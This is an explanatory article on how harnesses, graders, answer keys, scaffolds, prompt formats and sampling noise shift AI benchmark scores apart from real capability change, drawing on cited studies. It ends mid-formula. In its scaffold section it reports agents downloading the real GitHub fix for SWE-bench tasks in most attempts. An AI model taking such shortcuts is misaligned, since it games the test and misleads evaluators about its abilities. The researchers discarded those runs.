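# Separating capability change from grader and specification drift in benchmark scores

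## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each model gets a score, most often the percentage of tasks it completed correctly. Developers, customers and governments treat these scores as evidence of what a model can do and how fast the field is progressing. Benchmarking resembles testing people, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats models as the test takers and benchmark entries as the test items.

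A model's score can change when the test changes, even if the model stays the same. In June 2026, for example, the research organisation Epoch AI released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. To distinguish such changes from real differences between models, readers need to know the steps that lead from a question to a score.

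### From a question to a score

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Each question with its four options is an *item*, and each item has an answer key that records the right option. The task text and the key together make up the item's *specification*, which defines what counts as success.

Evaluators place each item inside a template to make the prompt the model receives. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found four different templates. One, from OpenAI, includes instructions to think step by step and end with a line giving the letter of the answer in a set format. Another, also from OpenAI, contains the question, the options and a request for only a final letter. The default temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, ranged from 0 to 1 across the four implementations.

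The model returns free text, often with paragraphs of working. The *harness* is the code that prompts and runs the model, captures this output and finds the answer in it, typically by searching for a pattern such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. A *grader* then applies the specification to the answer. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader can be a line of code that compares two letters and returns 1 or 0. The score is the average of these marks, and a *leaderboard* ranks models by score.

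In a coding benchmark, the specification includes software tests, and the grader runs the model's code against them. Where many different answers could be good, experts write a rubric that sets out the criteria for each level of marks, and a person or a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, does the marking. In agent benchmarks, a model works through a long task step by step. The harness for these benchmarks also includes a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in.

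Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "evaluation harness" for the whole infrastructure, including grading and averaging. The narrower sense of the term keeps the grader separate, which helps identify which part of the test changed a score.

### Capability change and instrument effect

Items, harness, specification and grader together form the *instrument*, everything that turns a model into a score. Write S(m, t) for the score of model m on instrument t. If the benchmark has n items and the model's mark on item i is sᵢ, then

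S(m, t) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A *capability change* is the difference between two models' scores on one instrument, S(m₂, t) − S(m₁, t). An *instrument effect* is the difference between one model's scores on two instruments, S(m, t₂) − S(m, t₁). Published comparisons often report S(m₂, t₂) − S(m₁, t₁) instead, which is a new model's score on the current test minus an old model's score on last year's. This difference combines both effects, and separating them requires more scores.

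An instrument effect can arise in the harness, which determines what the model is given and how its output is captured; in the specification, which determines what counts as right; or in the grader, which applies that standard to each answer. *Specification drift* is a change over time in what counts as success, and *grader drift* is a change over time in the marks given to the same answers under the same written criteria. Adding or dropping items also changes the instrument, but the old and new scores are then averages over different questions, and only results on the shared items can be compared directly.

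Small harness changes are routine. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two upgrades of the underlying software within two months, and a new default under which a run still counts even if 2% of its items fail. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number each time.

Evaluators can hold t fixed in more than one way. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of ten governmental members, separates the generation of outputs (prompts and settings) from their evaluation (criteria, rubrics and graders). It recommends that evaluation always be the same for every model under comparison. Its advice on generation depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. Evaluators may therefore give every model the same prompt or the same opportunity for prompt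 tuning. Both approaches are defensible, and they can produce different scores.

### One answer, four marks

In an invented example, the benchmark item is "A tank holds 250 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?" The written criterion is "31.25 minutes; accept reasonable rounding." A model outputs "The tank empties in about 31.3 minutes." The harness passes the whole reply to an LLM judge, which gives it a score of 1.

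The evaluators move the benchmark to a new harness that keeps only the text after the word "Answer:". The prompt never requested that word, so nothing reaches the judge and the mark is 0. If they instead keep the old harness but delete "accept reasonable rounding" from the criterion, the reply no longer matches and the mark is again 0. If they change only the judge, the newer one may treat one decimal place as too coarse and also give a 0.

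| What changed | What reaches the grader | Written criterion | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "about 31.3 minutes" | 31.25; accept reasonable rounding | 1 |
| Harness | nothing | 31.25; accept reasonable rounding | 0 |
| Specification | "about 31.3 minutes" | 31.25 | 0 |
| Grader | "about 31.3 minutes" | 31.25; accept reasonable rounding | 0 |

The model wrote the same sentence every time. A capability change would produce a different sentence under the original grader and specification. For example, a second model might reply "about 35 minutes" and get 0 for bad arithmetic.

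It can be hard to tell which source a change belongs to. If the maintainers add "to two decimal places" to the question, they change both the specification and what the model reads, so they can't just re-grade its old answer. A change to the template around the question is a harness change. The meaning of "reasonable rounding" can shift even if the wording stays the same. That is a specification change if the maintainers adopt a stricter reading and tell their graders to apply it, but a grader change if they decide nothing and a replacement judge happens to mark more strictly.

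The harness and the grader can also overlap. Epoch AI notes that in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, a second language model both extracts the answer and grades it. Without a record of what that model extracted, nobody can tell whether it failed to extract the answer correctly or graded it too harshly. A judge's verdict is also text that code must interpret. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers, A or B, was better. When their code could not parse a first-round verdict, it recorded A by default. They did not log how often this happened, so they decline to attribute the large shifts in the results to the debate.

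Corrections to a benchmark often change several sources of the score at once. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found grading that rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The 53-point gain came from changes in the measurement, not in the model, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much came from the grader, the specification or the harness.

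The same caution applies to a single item. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failure as an observation that still needs a diagnosis, since unclear wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. An unlucky attempt could also have caused it, without any change in the instrument.

### Sampling noise

Scores vary by chance even when the benchmark is fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that item over many attempts and εᵢ is the random deviation from that average on a single attempt. The choice of items adds a second source of randomness if one regards them as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions.

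The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value it would have over the whole pool. For marks of 1 and 0, with a proportion p correct out of n independent items, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 200 items at 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = √0.00105 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%. Larger benchmarks give narrower intervals, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

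Noise can look like an effect of the evaluation setup. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation in the same range when it repeated a single implementation. For a score of 77% on 198 items, the standard error is 3.0 points.

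The formula assumes that items are independent. DROP, a reading test, violates this assumption because it asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of them. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple method.

The right standard error also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar items. The simple standard error suits the wider population but is too large for the exact items, because it includes variation from sampling items, and these items are fixed. An instrument effect on a fixed set of items concerns only those items, so only random variation between attempts counts as noise.

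Repeating each item reduces that luck. In an example of Miller's, where item difficulty is spread evenly, run-to-run luck makes up two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), and averaging four attempts per item halves the total variance. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. It changes the model's behaviour, and according to NAAIMES outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Re-marking saved answers with deterministic code removes run-to-run luck, so every changed mark is due to the instrument. An LLM judge adds some noise because it may mark the same answer differently on two occasions.

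More data reduces noise but not instrument effects. A faulty extraction pattern that discards one correct answer in ten will still discard one in ten however many items the benchmark has.

### Success under stated conditions

S(m, t) measures success under stated conditions, which is narrower than the fixed quantity inside the model that "capability" suggests. The prompt on Epoch AI's FrontierMath page lists these conditions in unusual detail. The model may run Python code, for at most 30 seconds per call, and must submit its answer as a Python function. After 660,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), it must submit in its next message, and at 1,000,000 the session ends. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. A model that would have found the solution at 1.2 million tokens therefore gets the same 0 as one that could make no progress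 at all.

The notation also needs a convention for separating the model from the instrument. In one workable convention, m is the trained model itself and t includes everything around it: tools, token limits, the company that hosts the model, and reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The same model at low and high effort is then one m on two instruments. A leaderboard can instead list the two settings as separate entries, which does no harm if it does so consistently.

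These conditions can fail without anyone noticing. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary, it found that the effort setting didn't reach the model, which performed the same at all three effort levels. Some other hosts capped output below the roughly 32,000 tokens that the largest version of gpt-oss needs for GPQA-Diamond.

Token limits can greatly affect scores on agent tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on two software-engineering benchmarks rose by about 25% when the institute raised the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. If a score is still climbing when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

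AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. The capability change between two models, S(m₂, t) − S(m₁, t), therefore also depends on the instrument. It can be small at one token limit and large at another, even when the models and answer keys stay the same.

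## Prompt format, scoring method and answer extraction

Evaluators who agree on the questions, the answer key and the token limit still have to decide how to ask each question and how to tell which answer the model gave. These decisions can change scores even on multiple-choice tests, where every answer is one of a few letters. In 2023, the same model scored 15 points higher under one program than under another on the same multiple-choice questions.

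### Three ways to score one question

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question using those probabilities or a reply the model writes. *Letter scoring* compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token after the question, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. *Full-answer scoring* compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and its text. *Written-answer scoring* extracts the model's choice from its written reply.

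The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so harnesses add up logarithms. For an answer with tokens w₁ to w_L after a prompt q,

log P(answer) = log P(w₁ | q) + log P(w₂ | q, w₁) + … + log P(w_L | q, w₁ … w_{L−1})

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to get lower totals than short ones. A harness can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of tokens or characters. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Metrics* that the two corrections are not equivalent. Models split text into tokens differently, so two models that assign a text the same probability can still get different averages per token.

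The table below applies these methods to a question from MMLU, a test with about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The question asks how glucose gets into the muscle cell, and the right answer is A. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in full answer | Total log probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.28 | 12 | −14.4 | −1.2 |
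| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.12 | 8 | −12.8 | −1.6 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.10 | 6 | −9.0 | −1.5 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.05 | 10 | −19.0 | −1.9 |

Letter scoring picks A and gives the model 1. Full-answer scoring picks C, the shortest option, and gives 0, but dividing each option's log-probability by its number of tokens changes the pick to A and the score to 1. Suppose also that the most probable next token is "Glucose", at 0.35, and the model writes "Glucose enters the cell through GLUT4." A harness that accepts only the letter A would give this reply 0, while an LLM judge would probably give it 1.

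Letter scoring produces a result even when the model would not have written a letter. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case. They showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The harness compared the probabilities of those five numbers. But Qwen3-4B, a small open model, nearly always began by answering the quoted question instead, and in one test the median total probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. The harness rescaled these tiny values into what looked like a normal forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted the readers' success no better than chance. They improved when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The total probability of the permitted answers, which is 0.55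 in the glucose example, reveals the problem without an answer key.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the effect of the scoring method by giving four open models the same prompts. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 70B scored 65% with the plain total and 84% with the average per character. On medical exam questions, averaging per character lowered its score from 51% to 47%, and letter scoring gave it 25%, close to the result of guessing. The scoring method could also change the models' ranking. On the question set OpenBookQA, letter scoring put the much smaller Mistral 7B 3 points ahead of Llama 2 70B, but full-answer scoring with the plain total put it 11 points behind.

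### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all reported an "MMLU score". The test's creators at Berkeley wrote the original program, a Stanford group wrote HELM, and the non-profit EleutherAI wrote the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

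The prompts were almost identical. All three programs placed five solved examples before each question. The original and HELM prompts began with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI left out. HELM and EleutherAI added the label "Question:", EleutherAI also added "Choices:", and HELM had one extra space. The scoring methods differed much more. The original used letter scoring, HELM had the model write a letter, and EleutherAI used full-answer scoring.

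| Model | Original (letter) | HELM (written letter) | EleutherAI (full answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon 40B ranked first under the EleutherAI program and third under the other two. Falcon 7B overtook LLaMA 7B. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower with EleutherAI's program than with the original, while GPT-NeoX 20B scored 7 points higher, so adding a constant to every EleutherAI score could not have reproduced the original scores.

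In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, users also traced part of the gap to a fault in how the EleutherAI program split the question and answer into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One user reported that LLaMA 65B would score 63.7% with the fault corrected. EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard. Because several things changed together, readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much of the 15 points came from the prompt, the scoring method or the fault.

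A year later, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, compared developers' own MMLU scores with scores from HELM's standard procedure. They gave every model the same five examples per subject and had it write its answer as a letter, because some companies' services no longer provided token probabilities. Of 25 models, 11 scored within 1 point of the developer's figure. The largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1, which had a reported score of 78.5% and scored 73.5% on HELM. All eight models with unpublished weights scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher. Google's PaLM 2 had a higher reported score than Llama 3 70B, 81.2% to 79.5%, but a lower score on HELM, 78.6% to 79.3%.

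Developers' choice of prompting method explains some gaps of this kind. Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra using a special procedure with step-by-step reasoning, and compared it with a GPT-4 score from ordinary five-example prompting. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting.

Mai and Liang could not use exactly the same prompt for every model, because Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter." A short standard prompt can also understate what models can do. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models with prompts that elicited reasoning or came from automatic prompt optimisers, and reported significantly higher pooled scores than with HELM's baseline prompt.

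### Reading the answer from the text

Most harnesses extract the answer from a written reply by trying a list of text patterns in order. *ABCD* (2026) gives one for MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options. The code looks for "answer is" or, failing that, "Answer:" followed by a letter, then for the text of one of the options, and finally takes the last sentence. If nothing works, it chooses an option at random, so an unreadable reply to a ten-option question still has a one-in-ten chance of being marked correct. Other harnesses mark such replies as wrong.

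Simple answer-extraction patterns make systematic mistakes. A rule that takes the first letter from A to E would extract A from "A is tempting, but the answer is C". *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a script for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German a full stop separates thousands, so "1.000", meaning one thousand, can become 1. The model then appears worse at maths in German than in English.

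For mathematics, a harness can also check whether two expressions are equal. It puts both into a standard form, simplifies them with algebra software and compares the results, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count as right. Better checks can change a whole leaderboard, as the later rescoring with the tool Math-Verify did. The harness must still find the expression in the reply first.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many points models lose when their answers are extracted and when those answers are compared with the key. It gave 36 open models questions from 15 benchmarks and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. It compared scores from pattern-based extraction and matching rules with those from an LLM judge, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On open-ended maths, Llama 3 70B lost 30 points, nearly all because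 the harness could not find its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the harness found an answer in almost every Qwen-3 32B reply, but the model lost 24 points because the grader's exact comparison with the key rejected correct answers. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B lost no points and rose 6 places.

Model rankings also changed with the scoring method in two other comparisons. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B scores above Qwen-3 32B on MMLU under pattern matching, but below it when human markers or an LLM judge grade the answers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model had 101 failures under strict scoring in a test on Indian financial regulation. Only 8 remained after a judge reviewed most types of question, and the model's rank changed.

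The size of the loss depends on the format the prompt requests. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four open models the same questions in five formats, including plain text and JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. The JSON prompt prohibited markdown, but Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85% of its JSON replies with a markdown code marker. The harness could read only 2.8% of those replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5 72B. Some of the gaps may reflect Mehta's limit of 24 tokens per reply, which left almost no space for the format that asked models to reason before answering.

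Evaluators who save complete replies can fix a faulty extraction pattern and extract the answers again without rerunning the model. If they change the prompt, they have to rerun the model because its replies might be different.

### Templates and hosting companies

The four GPQA-Diamond implementations that Epoch AI compared differ in several settings at once, including the system message (a general instruction that comes before the question).

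| Implementation | Asks for reasoning | Required form of answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI harness | yes | none | none | 0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | yes | last line "Answer:" and a letter | depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | no | the option's letter | none | 1 |
| Groq openbench | no | last line "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

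Such differences had no significant effect on gpt-oss, and Epoch AI found that developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs. Its explanation is that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, depend less on the prompt in simple question-and-answer tests. Prompts still matter a great deal in agent tasks, where they are part of a scaffold.

Epoch AI names faults at the companies hosting models as the largest source of evaluation errors. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and counted a question as failed if errors persisted after up to three retries. Some hosts rejected requests because they received too many. Others returned empty or incomplete replies before the model had reached its token limit, and a few replies took longer than the ten minutes allowed. GLM-4.6, then a recent release, was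 affected more than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI normally resolves these faults before publishing its own scores.

Scores also depend on the interface a harness uses to send requests. On tau-bench, which tests agents that deal with simulated users, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

### Whether current models are less sensitive

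Models from 2023 could be very sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which scored 9% with the worst. Another early study, by Sclar and colleagues, found that changing spacing, separators and capital letters could shift scores by up to 76 points. Research reviewed in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that sensitivity fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but did not disappear.

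Models from 2024 were still very sensitive to prompt format. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 separators, the MMLU scores of four open models varied by 16 to 29 points, and the choice of separator could put any of the models they compared in first place. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with "@". But its average was 69%, so the lowest score was exceptional, and few evaluators would choose a question mark as a separator.

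Some apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models. When answers to ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When an LLM judge marked written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a good check for equivalent answers gave results as stable as the judge's.

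A stable average can still hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, which keeps the total score stable but is a problem for anyone studying particular questions.

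Tests of newer models mostly find small effects from ordinary rewording. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another prescribed a detailed method, and another asked for only a letter. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly, and Ku could rule out differences of more than 2 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Both models scored about 98% or higher, which left little room for improvement, but the scores of two small models that got around 60% also changed by less than 2 points. In *CombEval* (2026), models solved counting problems in two equivalent wordings. The share of problems that GPT-5.5 solved in both wordings was only 0.76% below its score on the original wording, while the drop was larger for weaker models.

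*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning and recorded the largest drop in score for each type of change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points to typos and other damage to words, 1.9 to stray characters around the prompt and 0.4 to paraphrasing. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to damaged words and 5.7 to paraphrasing, but it ran with minimal reasoning. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. The study used one run per condition, so chance accounts for some of these differences in results.

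Evaluators seldom add typos to a benchmark, so the results for paraphrasing and stray characters are a better guide to how a new template would affect scores. Judging by those results, current models are less sensitive than 2023 models to the changes evaluators usually make, provided that the models can reason before answering and the harness extracts their answers correctly. The remaining effects are often 2 points or less, but they can still change the ranking of closely matched models.

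### Format-following as a capability

Some marks lost to formatting reflect a real weakness in the model, because software that relies on a language model often needs output in an exact form and cannot use a correct answer it cannot parse. Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they handle format requirements. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.3% and 88.7% of a set of hard maths problems when they could reason in ordinary text, but their results diverged sharply under format constraints.

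This is a good reason to count format failures when the prompt states the format clearly and users need it. Phi-4, for example, broke an explicit rule when it used markdown. But it does little to justify accepting Qwen-3 32B's fall of 18 places, because the harness could find that model's answers and the exact comparison rejected them. Nor does it apply to a question mark between examples, which is not an instruction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that format-following is an important capability but argue that it should not distort measures of knowledge or reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* similarly recommends testing format-following separately, at least where the differences are as minor as bold or italic type.

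A benchmark can report the two skills separately. If unreadable replies get 0, then

accuracy = share of replies the harness can read × accuracy among those replies

Phi-4's score with JSON is 0.028 × 0.25 = 0.007, where the first factor is the share of replies that could be read and the second is the accuracy on those replies. Nearly all the marks were lost because replies could not be read, before any answer was checked. The 0.25 is not a reliable estimate of Phi-4's knowledge, because the few readable replies may be unusual.

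Counting format-following as a capability does not make scores from different formats comparable. If an older model was allowed to answer in plain text and a newer one had to use JSON, the difference between their scores still includes the effect of the format change.

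## Scaffolds and grading code in agent benchmarks

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, all inside software that the evaluators supply, so its score depends on more parts of the test setup than a score on a question-and-answer test does.

Tau-bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can change flight reservations for a customer, has most of these parts. The scaffold gives the model the airline's rules and tools for reading and changing a booking database. A second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. Each conversation, or *episode*, ends when the agent uses a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer writes a stop marker. The grader then carries out the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's actions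 led to the same result. The harness saves the agent's actions so that evaluators can replay them and re-grade the episode later.

Coding benchmarks run the agent in a *container*, an isolated software environment with its own limits on memory and time. If the container crashes, or the grader never starts, the harness often records an ordinary failure.

Two evaluators can also give agents different tools under the same benchmark name. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark implementations, includes the banking tasks from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The Inspect Evals version defaults to a simpler search tool than the one used for the official leaderboard, and the results are not directly comparable, according to its documentation.

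### One model in several scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a problem in a real software project. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. OpenAI (2025) reported a larger gap when it released o3-mini, which scored 39% in the open-source scaffold Agentless and 61% in an internal one.

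The same announcement led to a dispute over FrontierMath. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, and called the number provisional. In Epoch AI's own run, the model scored 11%. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote that he was "pretty sure" the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

Epoch AI lists three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful scaffold, more computation per problem, or a different set of problems, since OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 while Epoch used 290. The choice of problems probably cannot explain the gap alone. Over 32% of 180 is at least 58 problems, while 11% of 290 is about 32. If all 180 stayed in the later collection, at most ten of them were public problems that Epoch excluded, so OpenAI's run would have solved at least 48 of Epoch's 290,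 about 50% more than Epoch's run did. The scaffold and computation remain as explanations, but the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It then reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. For models it did not rerun, scores from before that date reflect the smaller budget.

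Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading commercial product to find out how much a model can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model makes comparisons harder, and evaluators may tune the scaffold to the benchmark.

### Comparing scaffold changes with reruns

Agent scores also vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score of the same model in the same scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. An 11-point scaffold effect is well outside that range, but a 3-point effect from single runs could be chance.

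Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns as a control. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds, which they call harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool. OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code add long instructions, tools for searching and editing files, and automatic shortening of the conversation when it grows too long. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models solved, with commas between repeated runs.

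| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was consistently best. Switching scaffolds changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed it on 26%. Liu and Han also ran four models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on those tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

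Some models showed larger effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on the easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, likely because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, just short of statistical significance. On the hardest tasks, though, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

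A single run could have been misleading. On the easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three scaffolds in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference on its own. When the two runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be significant about half the time.

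Some of the large scaffold effects reported come from faulty connections between the scaffold and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that several scaffolds started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. Network access also matters. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's actual fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

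Switching between well-connected, mature scaffolds thus usually changes a recent model's score by a few points, and occasionally by more, depending on the model. Even a modest effect matters when a leaderboard mixes scaffolds. In Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks for command-line agents, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in the scaffold Terminus 2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. In their developers' own scaffolds, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9%. Gemini's 7.8-point lead disappeared, though Claude's 3.1-point lead in the second comparison is close to the margin of error.

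### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold, then corrected grading

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench combined a scaffold effect with a grading effect. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's creators, reports the score in between. They also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that tests models in shared scaffolds. In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, an agent receives a published paper's code, installs the software needed to run it, runs it, and answers questions about the results.

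The model scored 42% in HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini, who found the grading errors, ran it in Claude Code, it scored 78% under the original grading. The HAL team then checked its answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth because a dataset it needed was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, with the model still failing two tasks. The scaffold accounts for 36 points of the rise, and the corrections for 17.

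One grading fault came from the way the team had allowed for rounding and random variation. They had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

x̄ ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

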